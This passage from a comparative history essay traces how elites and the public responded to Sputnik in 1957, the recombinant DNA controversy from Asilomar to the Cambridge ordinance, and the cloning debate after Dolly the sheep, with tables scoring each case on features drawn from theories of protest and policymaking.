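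His case has weak points. He reported that "only" half of Gallup's sample saw a blow to prestige, but half is a lot of people, and half of the Opinion Research Corporation's sample thought the country was behind. Several of the samples covered one city or state. Some people may also have been hiding their worry, as the journalist Samuel Lubell thought people in New Jersey were. Several of the questions were about the first satellite alone, and worry could easily have grown after the second Sputnik and the Vanguard explosion. Scientific American quotes Launius as saying that by then people were concerned, and with good reason.

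The evidence suggests that most Americans were curious, a bit embarrassed and fairly confident in October, and more worried by December. Very little of it looks like panic. The belief in a panic still mattered, because a senator who thinks voters are terrified will act much as he would if they were.

### Who turned it into a crisis

Eisenhower tried to calm people down. At a press conference on 9 October he said that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air" and that it posed no additional threat. He couldn't give his main reason for being relaxed. His government was developing a secret spy satellite, code-named CORONA, that only a few dozen people knew about, according to PBS's *Sputnik's Impact on America*. It would have to fly over other countries. Sputnik had just done so without a single diplomatic protest, and on 8 October an aide noted that the Russians had unintentionally done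 the United States a good turn.

The reporters instead reasoned, according to American Heritage, that a country able to orbit a satellite could also fire a warhead across the ocean at Washington. Sputnik was close to proof of that ability, which helps explain why it had so much more effect than the August missile test, for which there was only the Soviet government's word. Senator Richard Russell, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said Americans now knew "beyond a doubt" that the Russians had a long-range missile.

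In its monograph on the agency's origins, NASA calls Eisenhower's failure to see Sputnik's psychological effect his greatest error. Critics thought him out of touch, and the Democratic governor of Michigan wrote a poem about a golfing president and an Uncle Sam asleep under a communist sky. Yanek Mieczkowski's *Eisenhower's Sputnik Moment* (2013) is much more favorable and credits him with refusing to panic. Eisenhower was right about the military balance, since the "missile gap" his opponents campaigned on turned out not to exist. But he was wrong to expect his assurances to settle the matter when he couldn't show his evidence.

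Senate Democrats had the most to gain. George Reedy, an adviser to Senate Democratic leader Lyndon Johnson, recalled in the Space Settlement Institute's *George Reedy Interview (1992)* that a fellow Democrat, Charles Brewton, came to see him in Texas and argued that the space issue could "clobber the Republicans" and make Johnson president. Reedy wrote Johnson a long memo on 17 October. McDougall's *Shooting the Moon* quotes an aide's memo that made the same promise and added that the issue would unify the Democratic party.

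Johnson's motives were probably mixed. He remembered real shock at the idea that another country could overtake the United States. Accounts differ on how quickly he moved. Reedy recalled that he left the subject alone for about two weeks and that Johnson was reluctant at first. According to the Vanguard history, Johnson's subcommittee opened an inquiry within hours and questioned Vanguard's director on 9 October. Reedy was speaking 35 years later, so the dated record is more reliable. The public hearings began on 25 November and, according to NASA's *60 years ago*, lasted six weeks and produced more than 1,300 pages of testimony from 73 expert witnesses.

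The Army also had a plan ready. In 1955 the government had turned down its proposal for a satellite and chosen the Navy's Vanguard instead. General John Medaris, who ran the Army's missile agency in Alabama, later asked twice for permission to prepare a backup. He was refused both times but kept spare rockets in storage anyway. By coincidence, he was at a cocktail party with the incoming Defense Secretary, Neil McElroy, on 4 October when news of Sputnik arrived. Medaris's chief engineer, Wernher von Braun, begged McElroy for approval and sixty days to launch a satellite. Medaris thought ninety more realistic. He then ordered work to begin without authorization, and worried about the money until formal approval arrived on 8 November. Explorer 1 launched 84 days later.

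Educators had been waiting even longer. Bryn Mawr College's *Education in Crisis* records that *Parents' Magazine* warned of a "coming international brains race" in November 1956. The Senate had repeatedly passed bills to help pay for school buildings and teachers' salaries, but they had died in the House. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee responsible, blamed business lobbying and quarrels over communism, race and religion. In an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), he took credit for a memo urging his chairman, Lister Hill, to use Sputnik to get an education bill through. The U.S. Senate's *Sputnik Spurs Passage of the National Defense Education Act* dates the memo to the day of the launch, though McClure's own chronology seems to put it in November.

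McClure and his colleagues then asked scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they wanted, and kept the requests Congress might accept. They found an ally in the House in Carl Elliott, who had been introducing education bills for years. For the hearings they recruited witnesses such as Edward Teller, whose work on the hydrogen bomb made it awkward to call the bill socialism. McClure thought the title he had invented for the bill was horrible, but he said it worked because nobody could attack it.

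This is close to a textbook case of Kingdon's policy window, except that the window also changed the solution. The education lobby had mainly wanted buildings and salaries. According to Federal Education Policy's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, the new law funded fellowships, student loans and the teaching of science, mathematics and modern languages. These were the parts of education that one could plausibly describe as defence. The people involved overlapped too, as Brewton, who persuaded Reedy to take up space, had once run Hill's office.

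**The press** connected these groups with each other and with the public. Robert Hotz, editor of the trade magazine *Aviation Week*, wrote a series of editorials accusing a "clique of leaders" of letting the country fall behind. Many editors were surely reporting alarm they found in Washington, while officials there read their reports as evidence of alarm in the country. This loop is a good example of what Kasperson and colleagues called social amplification, except that for much of October the officials were more alarmed than the public.

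### A race response without a mass movement

We can score Sputnik on the eight features from the theories of protest and policymaking, using what was true on launch day.

| Feature | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 |
|---|---|
| Suddenness | Fairly high. The news spread overnight, but only about half of Gallup's respondents said it surprised them |
| Visibility to non-experts | High. Amateurs with short-wave sets could hear it, and broadcasters played the signal to everyone else |
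| Personal stake | Moderate. Nuclear attack was a serious fear but a distant one, and daily life went on as before |
| Clear attribution | High. Nobody credible doubted who had launched it |
| An identifiable opponent | High. The Soviet Union, and for Democrats also Eisenhower |
| Prior organization | High among officers, legislators and education lobbies, low among the general public |
| A ready remedy | High. The Army had a rocket and Congress had old education bills |
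| Division among experts | Low about the fact, high about its importance. The admiral in charge of naval research called it a hunk of iron |

The reaction split along the same lines as the sixth row. People who already belonged to an organization with demands acted quickly and won a great deal. Ordinary citizens had no such organization to join, and no mass march or petition drive for an American satellite followed.

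Thousands of amateurs helped track Sputnik. On the first night, the body coordinating American research for the Geophysical Year asked a league of 70,000 amateur radio operators for help, and their reports helped scientists compute the orbit by eight the next morning. Volunteer teams of sky-watchers made most of the about 363 confirmed sightings. They saw the spent rocket casing, which was following the satellite around the Earth. This was mass participation, but as a hobby and a service to science, with no political demand.

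Sputnik's effect on voting is harder to judge. The Democrats won heavily in the congressional elections of November 1958, and Sputnik may have helped them, but that year's recession is at least as good an explanation.

The direction of the response is much clearer than its size. Almost every proposal available in October 1957 called for building or spending more. The threat was that a rival had the technology, so giving it up would have made no sense to anyone who felt threatened. Even a Pentecostal peace activist in North Carolina who disliked the idea of a contest with Moscow called in an editorial for an American satellite, launched as a gesture of friendship. Commentators have since described AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go as a "Sputnik moment" for China, and have used the same phrase for the Chinese AI model DeepSeek. They usually mean this kind of race.

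The race also continued for a decade without much popular enthusiasm. *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003) collects polls from the 1960s. Throughout the decade, between 45% and 60% of Americans thought the government was spending too much on space. In only one poll, taken around the landing in July 1969, did a majority (53%) consider the Moon programme worth its cost.

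## Case history: recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1978

In 1973 biologists showed that they could join genes from almost any two organisms, and some of them soon asked their colleagues to hold back. The push for restraint began with the people who had the most to gain from going faster. It spread from a conference in New Hampshire to a city council in Massachusetts and then to Congress, but most Americans took no part.

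### What gene splicing showed

A gene is a stretch of DNA, the molecule that carries an organism's inherited instructions. Bacteria make enzymes that cut DNA at particular points, and in 1972 a doctoral student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, isolated one called EcoRI. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, then discovered that EcoRI leaves "sticky" ends, short loose strands that will pair with those on any other DNA cut by the same enzyme, whatever organism the DNA came from.

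Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used EcoRI to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria carry and can pass to one another. Each plasmid made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. They put the hybrid into *E. coli*, a bacterium common in the human gut. The bacteria copied it and became resistant to both antibiotics. With several colleagues, they soon put toad DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacteria copied that too.

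Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the alarm to 1971, before the technique was ready. Fredrickson later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, through most of the controversy. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was planning to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. When Mertz, who worked with him, described the plan at a summer course, the microbiologist Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object. Pollack feared that if the hybrid got into *E. coli*, it might spread a cancer virus from one person's gut to another's. Berg consulted other scientists and postponed putting the hybrid into *E. coli*.

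Nobody knew whether the danger was real. Millions of people had accidentally received SV40 in polio vaccine, and the available records showed no extra cancer. But the biologists knew their lab practices were casual. Many had come from chemistry with little training in handling germs, and some still sucked up cultures by mouth through a tube plugged with cotton.

### From a letter to a set of rules

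Boyer described the splicing work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids in June 1973, and somebody called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." That afternoon two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. On the last morning, the people still there took about half an hour to vote for a letter asking the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee. *Science* published the letter in September.

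The Academy turned to Berg, who met six colleagues at MIT in April 1974. One of them, Norton Zinder, said that if they had "any guts at all" they would tell people to stop. In July Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new combinations of antibiotic resistance, or that would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to plasmids or other viruses. The eleven signers, including Cohen and Boyer, admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked NIH to draw up guidelines and called for an international meeting early the next year.

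According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium, which is far more than the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause achieved. But the Berg letter asked for much less. Its moratorium covered only some of the work in one field, and scientists could expect to reconsider it within a year. Several of the people with the most to lose by stopping had signed the letter.

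The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. Berg chose the roughly 150 participants, nearly all molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organizers, opened by warning that if those present could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

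They nearly didn't agree. Specialists in plasmids, viruses and animal cells each suspected the others of wanting to restrict their work. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, helped by promoting "biological containment", the use of bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the lawsuits that could follow an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up setting the rules. Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves. The organizers worked through the night on a statement that let most work resume under safeguards. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the Berg letter seven months earlier.

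NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules the next day, and full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment. P1 was ordinary good practice, P3 required a laboratory with lower air pressure than outside so that air leaked in, and P4 added airlocks and showers. They also set three levels of biological containment, from EK1, a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, to EK3. At EK2, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory. The guidelines bound scientists funded by NIH but not private companies.

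*Doomsday*, a 1977 Time article, claimed that newspapers had paid little attention until Asilomar and then printed scare headlines. Fredrickson remembered that the reporters who attended covered it respectfully. Both may be right, since other editors and headline writers had not attended the four-day meeting. Either way, Asilomar made more news than the splicing itself because people could easily understand that scientists were frightened of their own experiments.

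### Cambridge, Massachusetts

The dispute in Cambridge started over Harvard's plan to put a P3 laboratory in the city. Barbara Ackerman, a city councillor, went to a quiet university meeting about it, and a local weekly newspaper ran an exposé. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, then called a public hearing for 23 June 1976, which happened to be the day NIH released its guidelines.

In a recording in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), Vellucci told Harvard's scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet", meaning abbreviations, because most people in the room were laypeople. He warned that something like Frankenstein might crawl out of the laboratory. According to GBH's *Fifty years later Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026), he complained at the hearing that some people took such remarks as a joke, and said they were his way of describing what happens when scientists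 combine genes in a new way.

Hundreds of people came to the council's meetings. On 7 July, after a second hearing, the council voted 5 to 4 to ask for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 work, and Harvard and MIT complied. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists and activists, objected in its statement *Current Opinion* (1976) that the moratorium left out lower-level experiments, which the group considered potentially just as dangerous, and that Harvard's representatives had arranged the list of speakers on both sides.

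The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), Sullivan explained that he hadn't chosen a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have spent their time trying to win over the neutral members. He ruled out a board of biologists because they were the people who disagreed, and few had an open mind. So he picked residents from different parts of the city, none of whom did research in biology. They included a nun from a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse, a doctor who specialized in infectious diseases, and Sheldon Krimsky, a university teacher who later wrote a history of the controversy.

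The health commissioner, who was supposed to chair the board, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest. Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, chaired the remaining eight members. They met twice a week for about four months and, as Cambridge Day put it, ran themselves like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians.

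The board concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra precautions. Its members did not simply defer to the scientists. According to Krimsky's comments in *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an account by two Science for the People members, the board noticed how often claims of safety rested on analogy and very little data. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist who supported the research, and George Wald, a Harvard Nobel laureate who opposed it, both praised the board's work, according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*. Meselson's one reservation was that the board required EK2 bacteria in every P3 experiment, a precaution he thought would make even P4 experiments safe.

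On 7 February 1977 the council rejected Vellucci's proposal for a total ban. Park and Thacher give the vote on a ban as 6 to 5, which can't be right for a nine-member council. The council then passed the board's recommendations 9 to 0. Vellucci voted yes but filed an affidavit recording his opposition. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes Ackerman's argument that a ban would only send scientists to "their basements in Belmont", a neighbouring town.

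City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) was the first American law to regulate this research. Besides the EK2 rule, it had these main provisions:

- Universities had to train staff, write a safety manual and try to check whether experimental bacteria were surviving in laboratory workers' guts.
- Each university's safety committee had to include a technician and an outsider from the community.
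- A new city committee would review every proposal and inspect the laboratories.
- Anything more hazardous than P3 with EK2 was illegal within the city.
- Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close their laboratory.

Park and Thacher called the requirements significantly stricter than NIH's, while Time called them only slightly stricter. Time's description seems more accurate about the limits on scientists, since most experiments could proceed, but the larger change was that a city now had the right to check their work.

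Many Harvard professors resented the seven-month delay. *Red Tape and DNA*, a 1978 student newspaper report by Chira, describes a Harvard group that believed the moratorium had kept it from making a discovery that Californian researchers made in spring 1977. But Harvard's new P3 laboratories weren't due to be ready until that May or June, so the moratorium probably explains only part of the lost time.

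### Why there and not elsewhere

People in other university towns also argued about gene splicing. In Ann Arbor in early 1976, University of Michigan faculty member Susan Wright challenged the university's plans for a laboratory. The university held a two-day forum that drew more than 600 people, and two faculty committees then approved the research almost unanimously. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* also lists local reviews in Bloomington, Madison, Princeton, Berkeley and San Diego.

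Cambridge and Ann Arbor both had a planned laboratory, expert critics and a large audience. The clearest difference is that elected politicians took over the decision in Cambridge, while in Ann Arbor it stayed inside the university. Park and Thacher describe long resentment in Cambridge of Harvard and MIT, which had expanded into working-class neighbourhoods while industrial jobs disappeared and students and well-paid newcomers filled the housing. Many politicians could not safely ignore another decision that Harvard had made without asking. The city also had unusually many dissenting scientists, some with Harvard and MIT posts, so councillors who doubted the official view could always find an expert who shared their doubts.

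Cambridge may also look more exceptional than it was, because historians know less about disputes that nobody recorded on tape. *A Controversy On Tape*, a 2025 history of the debate, says Charles Weiner's oral history collection preserved the Cambridge events so well that they became the founding myth of the American controversy.

The eight features from the theories of protest give very different scores for the technical demonstration and for the local dispute three years later.

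| Feature | Gordon Conference, June 1973 | Harvard's laboratory, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Suddenness | High for the specialists in the room, very low for everyone else | Moderate. The plan was news to residents, but the technique was three years old |
| Visibility to non-experts | Low. It was a talk about enzymes | Low for the bacteria, high for the building |
| Personal stake | Mostly for laboratory workers | High. Residents could imagine catching something |
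| Clear attribution | High | High |
| An identifiable opponent | None. The people giving the warning were doing the work | Harvard |
| Prior organization | Low outside the profession | Moderate. Science for the People had members nearby |
| A ready remedy | Little beyond asking for a committee | High. The council could delay the work and add to NIH's new rules |
| Division among experts | Low at first | High and very public |

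The technique was essentially the same in both columns. Ordinary people got involved once it was tied to a specific place and they had a council to complain to.

Even then, few people got involved. The Coalition for Responsible Genetic Research, the main national alliance, had just over 500 individual and group members when it announced itself in March 1977, and it kept one lobbyist in Washington. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that helped fund the coalition, also sued to make NIH complete an environmental review before research proceeded. The activist Jeremy Rifkin interrupted a National Academy forum. Park and Thacher, who wanted a mass movement, admitted that very little mass organizing had happened. By the definition used here, this was an elite response with some intense local participation.

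### Why Congress passed nothing

Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts held his first hearings two months after Asilomar. *Germ Line Gene Editing*, a law review article, records that he accused the participants of making public policy, and of doing so in private. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* counts at least twelve bills between 1976 and 1979, and none became law.

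In 1977, Congress considered two approaches to regulating recombinant DNA research. Kennedy's bill would have created an independent eleven-member commission, including six non-biologists, to license and inspect laboratories. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reported that violators could have faced fines of up to $10,000 a day. Cities could have kept stricter rules. The House bill from Paul Rogers of Florida would have left regulation with the federal health department, which included NIH, and much of the enforcement with local safety committees. Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a paper for Rogers's subcommittee, described the House bill as a two-year interim measure to extend the NIH safety rules to private work.

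After Cambridge, many academics and drug companies that had fought legal controls supported a national law because it could stop other cities from writing their own. They turned against Kennedy's version because it wouldn't stop cities from doing so and would give laypeople a majority on the commission. Harlyn Halvorson, a biologist at Brandeis University, organized leaders of more than two dozen scientific groups behind a set of principles that the House bill mostly met. Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, quotes a university lobbyist who hoped the Senate would delay Kennedy's bill so that it could "fester awhile".

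Harvard lobbied the House especially hard. It formed "Friends of DNA" with two other universities, and the group hired a lobbyist and sent a newsletter to about 75 universities. A House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Some congressional staff found Harvard arrogant. Watson campaigned against any legislation and, according to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, regretted having supported the moratorium.

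The scientists' most effective argument was probably that they had been wrong about the hazards. In June 1977 most of the biologists at another Gordon Conference said publicly that they and others had exaggerated them. A meeting at Falmouth the same year concluded that the standard laboratory *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut germ. Kennedy postponed his bill in September. Jonathan King, an MIT biologist and one of the critics, thought NIH was loosening its rules without a proper programme to measure the risks.

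Lobbying was one of several obstacles to legislation. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) partly blames hostility between the House committee's chairman and the chairman of the subcommittee that was shaping the bill. Members also disagreed about whether federal rules should override local ones, and this was still holding up the Senate in 1978. Fredrickson gave Congress a reason to wait, because NIH already had guidelines and could revise them quickly. These explanations may all be partly right, and they are hard to separate. But legislators could let the bills die with little fear of voters, since hardly anyone outside the laboratories, the activist groups and a few university towns was asking for legislation. NIH's revised guidelines, which took effect in January 1979, relaxed the rules for *E. coli* experiments.

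### Two readings of Asilomar

On the favourable reading, scientists saw a possible danger before anyone else, stopped their research, worked out precautions and resumed. The National Library of Medicine's account of researchers' responsibilities takes this view, and considerable evidence supports it. Scientists kept to the moratorium despite some harm to their careers, and three decades of research produced no accidental epidemic. The account also credits the scientists with calming the public, which is harder to accept given the headlines after Asilomar and the hearings in Cambridge.

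Krimsky and Wright interpret the same events as a way for molecular biologists to keep control. In their account, the organizers defined the problem as germs escaping from laboratories, which made it one that only molecular biologists could solve. This definition left out who would own the technology, what people should use it for, and whether anyone should alter human genes. Wright's later *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy* follows the rise and fall of the controls in the United States and Britain.

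The record of the meeting supports much of this. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* gives the conference's purpose as reviewing progress and dealing with "potential biohazards". The conference never formally discussed an open letter from Science for the People, which said that molecular biologists could not regulate the field alone. South Seattle Emerald's fiftieth-anniversary article, *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), adds that the organizers largely left out biological weapons because they thought a 1972 treaty already covered these. Three of the Soviet scientists who attended were hiding their links to their country's secret weapons work.

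Still, the organizers may not have narrowed the agenda to keep power. They could barely agree on containment levels in three and a half days, and might have agreed on nothing if they had added patents and eugenics. The Cambridge board, which had no scientists to protect, also kept to laboratory safety because the city had told it to. Its members acknowledged that the controversy raised social and ethical questions beyond their remit, and wrote that these needed the widest possible discussion.

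Other retrospectives focus on the precedent Asilomar set rather than its rules. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar's real legacy is the model of scientists governing themselves, which people still hold up for other technologies. *Issues in Science and Technology* disputes the history behind that model, because self-policing was only a small part of a process that also involved city councils, citizens and federal officials. It also notes that Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry after passing its ordinance. The presence of Harvard and MIT probably mattered more, but the ordinance evidently didn't drive the industry away.

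## Case history: Dolly the sheep, 1997

News of Dolly, the cloned sheep, reached the president of the United States a day after it appeared in a newspaper, whereas concern about gene splicing had taken three years to spread from a biologists' conference to a city council. Within a week, pollsters found that about nine in ten Americans opposed cloning people, although nobody had tried it. Yet hardly anyone marched against it, and the United States still has no comprehensive federal ban on human cloning.

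### One lamb from 277 eggs

Biologists had already cloned animals from embryo cells, which have not fully specialized. Most thought an adult cell couldn't return to an unspecialized state. Cloning experiments with adult frog cells had produced tadpoles but never adult frogs.

Ian Wilmut's team at the Roslin Institute, a farm-animal research centre near Edinburgh, started with cells from the udder of a six-year-old ewe. They limited the cells' nutrients for five days to stop them dividing. Then they removed the genetic material from another sheep's unfertilized egg and used an electric pulse to fuse the egg with an udder cell. The pulse also started the egg developing, now with the udder cell's genes.

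Cloning rarely worked. *Viable offspring derived from fetal and adult mammalian cells* (Wilmut, Schnieke and colleagues, 1997) reported that 29 of 277 eggs fused with adult cells developed well enough to transfer into 13 ewes. One ewe became pregnant, and Dolly was born on 5 July 1996. The team also cloned lambs from fetal and embryo cells. Across all the pregnancies, it lost 62% of the fetuses seen on scans, about ten times the usual rate after natural mating.

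The team expected the method to help with copying prize livestock and altering animals' genes. Its paper never mentions human beings.

### The first two weeks

The Roslin Institute had more than seven months to prepare and still lost control of the announcement. *Nature* planned to publish the paper on Thursday 27 February 1997 and told journalists in advance, on condition that they hold the story until Wednesday evening. Griffin, the institute's assistant director, recalls in *Dolly* that two phone calls late on Saturday 22 February warned that the *Observer* would run it the next day.

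The *Observer* put Dolly on its front page on Sunday 23 February. *Scientists clone adult sheep* (McKie, 1997) brought up human cloning in the third paragraph, along with *Brave New World* and *The Boys from Brazil*, a film about clones of Hitler. It also reported that cloning a person would be illegal in Britain and that scientists said no responsible biologist would support it.

On Monday most newspapers had the story, and American television networks were broadcasting live from vans in Roslin's car park. The same day, President Clinton wrote to Harold Shapiro, chair of the recently appointed National Bioethics Advisory Commission, asking for a review within 90 days. That week Senator Christopher Bond, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill against federal funding of human cloning. BioCentury's *Drawing the line at humans* (1997) lists a Democrat among the bill's sponsors. When the scientific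 paper came out on Thursday, Griffin found it an anticlimax. Roslin and its partners had answered more than 2,000 phone calls in a week.

On Tuesday 4 March Clinton barred federal agencies from paying for human cloning. He explained in *Remarks Announcing the Prohibition on Federal Funding for Cloning of Human Beings* (Clinton, 1997) that existing limits on embryo research had loopholes. When a reporter asked how much money was going to human cloning, he replied that as far as he knew there was none. He also asked private laboratories to refrain from it voluntarily, and said the biotechnology companies his staff had called seemed glad to. The fastest policy response in this case therefore imposed almost no burden on anyone.

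Maclean's (1997) reported on 10 March that the Vatican had condemned the work and that the British government, "with an eye on the storm", had announced an end to Roslin's funding. Whatever funding it lost, Roslin went on to clone Polly and Molly with the company PPL Therapeutics. The sheep made a human blood-clotting protein in their milk.

### Why a sheep made people think of people

Public debate quickly moved past the animals. Times Higher Education's *Led by the nose into clone cuckoo land* (1997) complained in March that the effect on farming had "barely been mentioned". This was partly because the public already feared the mass production of human beings. The Independent's *The sheep that shook the world* traced that fear to H. G. Wells, Aldous Huxley and eugenics, a subject Hitler had made taboo. Wilmut called the idea of cloning people "just fanciful", according to The Independent,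 but the president was talking about people "trying to play God".

Old fears can't fully explain the reaction to Dolly, because earlier experiments could have raised the same fears. Wilmut's group had published clones made from sheep embryo cells in March 1996, and these drew only what Scientific American's *A Clone in Sheep's Clothing* (1997) called "some heated news coverage". In 1993, researchers at George Washington University had split human embryos. Time's *Cloning* reported that 58% of Americans then thought human cloning was morally wrong, well below the figures after Dolly, even though the 1993 experiment used human cells and Dolly's didn't.

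Dolly probably alarmed the public more than embryo splitting had because she was cloned from an adult cell. Splitting an embryo makes twins, but cloning an adult cell copies someone who already exists, so anybody could imagine copying a dead child, a dictator or themselves. The bioethics commission called such a clone a "delayed" genetic twin and thought this prospect had caused the overwhelming public concern.

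Griffin doubted that the public was so concerned. Roslin received little mail from the public compared with the many press calls, which suggested to him that people were "much more sanguine" than the media and were enjoying the scare as they would an episode of *The X-Files*. He had an interest in believing this, and the polls contradict him. In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), a survey of 1,005 adults that February, 69% said the possibility of cloning humans scared them. But the small amount of mail is fair evidence that few people were concerned enough to act.

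### What the commission could agree on

The commission first met to discuss cloning on 13 March. *The Ethics of Cloning* (Pollner, 1997) describes animal-rights activists in sheep costumes who disrupted the meeting to announce that cloning was "baaad". This was one of the few protests in the affair, and it was about animals.

The witnesses disagreed about almost everything else. Albert Moraczewski, speaking for the American Catholic bishops' conference, called human cloning intrinsically wrong. Moshe Tendler, a rabbi and biologist, urged the commission not to recommend a ban on research. John Robertson, a law professor, thought infertile couples should be able to use cloning if it proved safe. Shirley Tilghman, a developmental biologist at Princeton, warned that a clone might carry mutations that were harmless in an udder cell but would be in every cell of the clone's body.

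Safety was the objection everybody could accept. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Cloning Human Beings*, delivered on 9 June 1997, concluded that trying to clone a child was "morally unacceptable" at that time because it was too dangerous for the fetus and the child. The commission recommended a federal ban covering both public and private laboratories, which would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Members could not agree on other objections, such as harm to a child's sense of individuality, and asked for more national debate.

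The commission also did not address the ethics of embryo research. Its proposed law would have banned creating a cloned child but allowed private laboratories to make cloned embryos for research. This drew criticism from very different sides. Baptist Press warned that private clinics could clone embryos. RAFI, a group that campaigned on technology and farming and is now called the ETC Group, accused the commission of reducing a broad moral debate to a question of safety. The narrow scope let 18 people sign one report in about a hundred days, but it postponed the argument that would later stop Congress from passing a ban.

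Clinton sent Congress a bill straight away. Seven months later nobody in either chamber had sponsored it.

### Richard Seed and the Senate

The next push came in early January 1998, when Richard Seed, a Chicago physicist who had made no technical demonstration, said he would clone a person before Congress could stop him. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientist Announces Plans for the First Human Clone* reported that he claimed to have a team of doctors and eight volunteers, but that he had no university or laboratory post and several people who knew him doubted he would do it.

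Politicians reacted at once. Clinton devoted his whole weekly radio address to human cloning, according to Seachrist, who covered Washington for the trade newspaper BioWorld. The Food and Drug Administration announced that existing law let it regulate human cloning, and that trying it without the agency's approval would be illegal. The Guttmacher Institute (1998) counted 40 bills in 22 state legislatures between January and March. California had already passed a five-year ban in 1997, and Michigan and Rhode Island passed laws in 1998.

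Times Higher Education thought Seed had ended the political quibbling and made legislation necessary, but in Washington he started a new dispute. Senators Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy, both Democrats, proposed a ten-year ban on cloning people. A day later, Seachrist reported a Republican bill from Bond and two colleagues that would ban it permanently and also outlaw using the technique to make human embryos. Trent Lott, the majority leader, tried to bring the Republican bill to the floor without the usual committee stage, but Feinstein blocked it.

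On 11 February the Senate voted 42 to 54 against ending the delay, 18 votes short of the 60 that Lott needed. Senators could oppose human cloning and still vote no. Strom Thurmond, a conservative Republican from South Carolina, told the chamber that there was "no acceptable justification" for replicating a human being, but then raised concerns about the bill (Congressional Record, 1998). The biotechnology industry's lobbyists called the result "a substantial victory", according to Seachrist. The Democratic bill never came to a vote either.

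The cycle repeated three years later. In December 2000 and January 2001 two more groups announced plans to clone people, and in July 2001 the House passed a ban on all human cloning, including embryos, by 265 to 162. That November a Massachusetts company said it had cloned human embryos. Baptist Press reported that cloning opponents then failed to get even a six-month moratorium through the Senate. The House passed its ban again in 2003, and again the Senate didn't act. The New Atlantis' *The Threat of Human Cloning* (2015) still called for a definitive American prohibition.

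Europe moved faster on the point everyone agreed about, a ban on cloning people. On 12 January 1998, during the uproar over Seed, 19 countries signed a Council of Europe protocol that prohibits creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. Governments had drafted it before Seed spoke. It came into force in 2001, but only for the countries that ratified it.

The American dispute over cloning was repeated among governments at the United Nations. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, but other countries, including the United States, insisted that it also ban cloning embryos for research. After years of deadlock, the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead of a treaty in March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with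 human dignity", a phrase each government can interpret for itself.

### What the polls asked

For decades, survey respondents gave nearly the same answers about cloning a person, but their answers about cloning for research varied widely with the wording of the question. *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001) collects many of the early results, and Gallup's *Cloning* has the longest series.

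| Date | What pollsters asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | Whether human cloning is morally wrong | 58% yes |
| February 1997 | Whether cloning humans is a good or bad idea, and morally acceptable or not | 93% bad idea, 89% unacceptable |
| 1997, after Dolly | Whether human cloning would be bad for humanity, and morally wrong | 87% bad, 88% wrong |
| May 2001 | Whether cloning humans is morally acceptable or morally wrong | 88% wrong, 7% acceptable |
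| November 2001 | Cloning "designed specifically to result in the birth of a human being" | 88% opposed |
| November 2001 | Cloning not meant to produce a birth but "designed to aid medical research" | 54% in favour, 41% opposed |
| May 2002 | Cloning "human embryos for use in medical research" | 34% in favour, 61% opposed |
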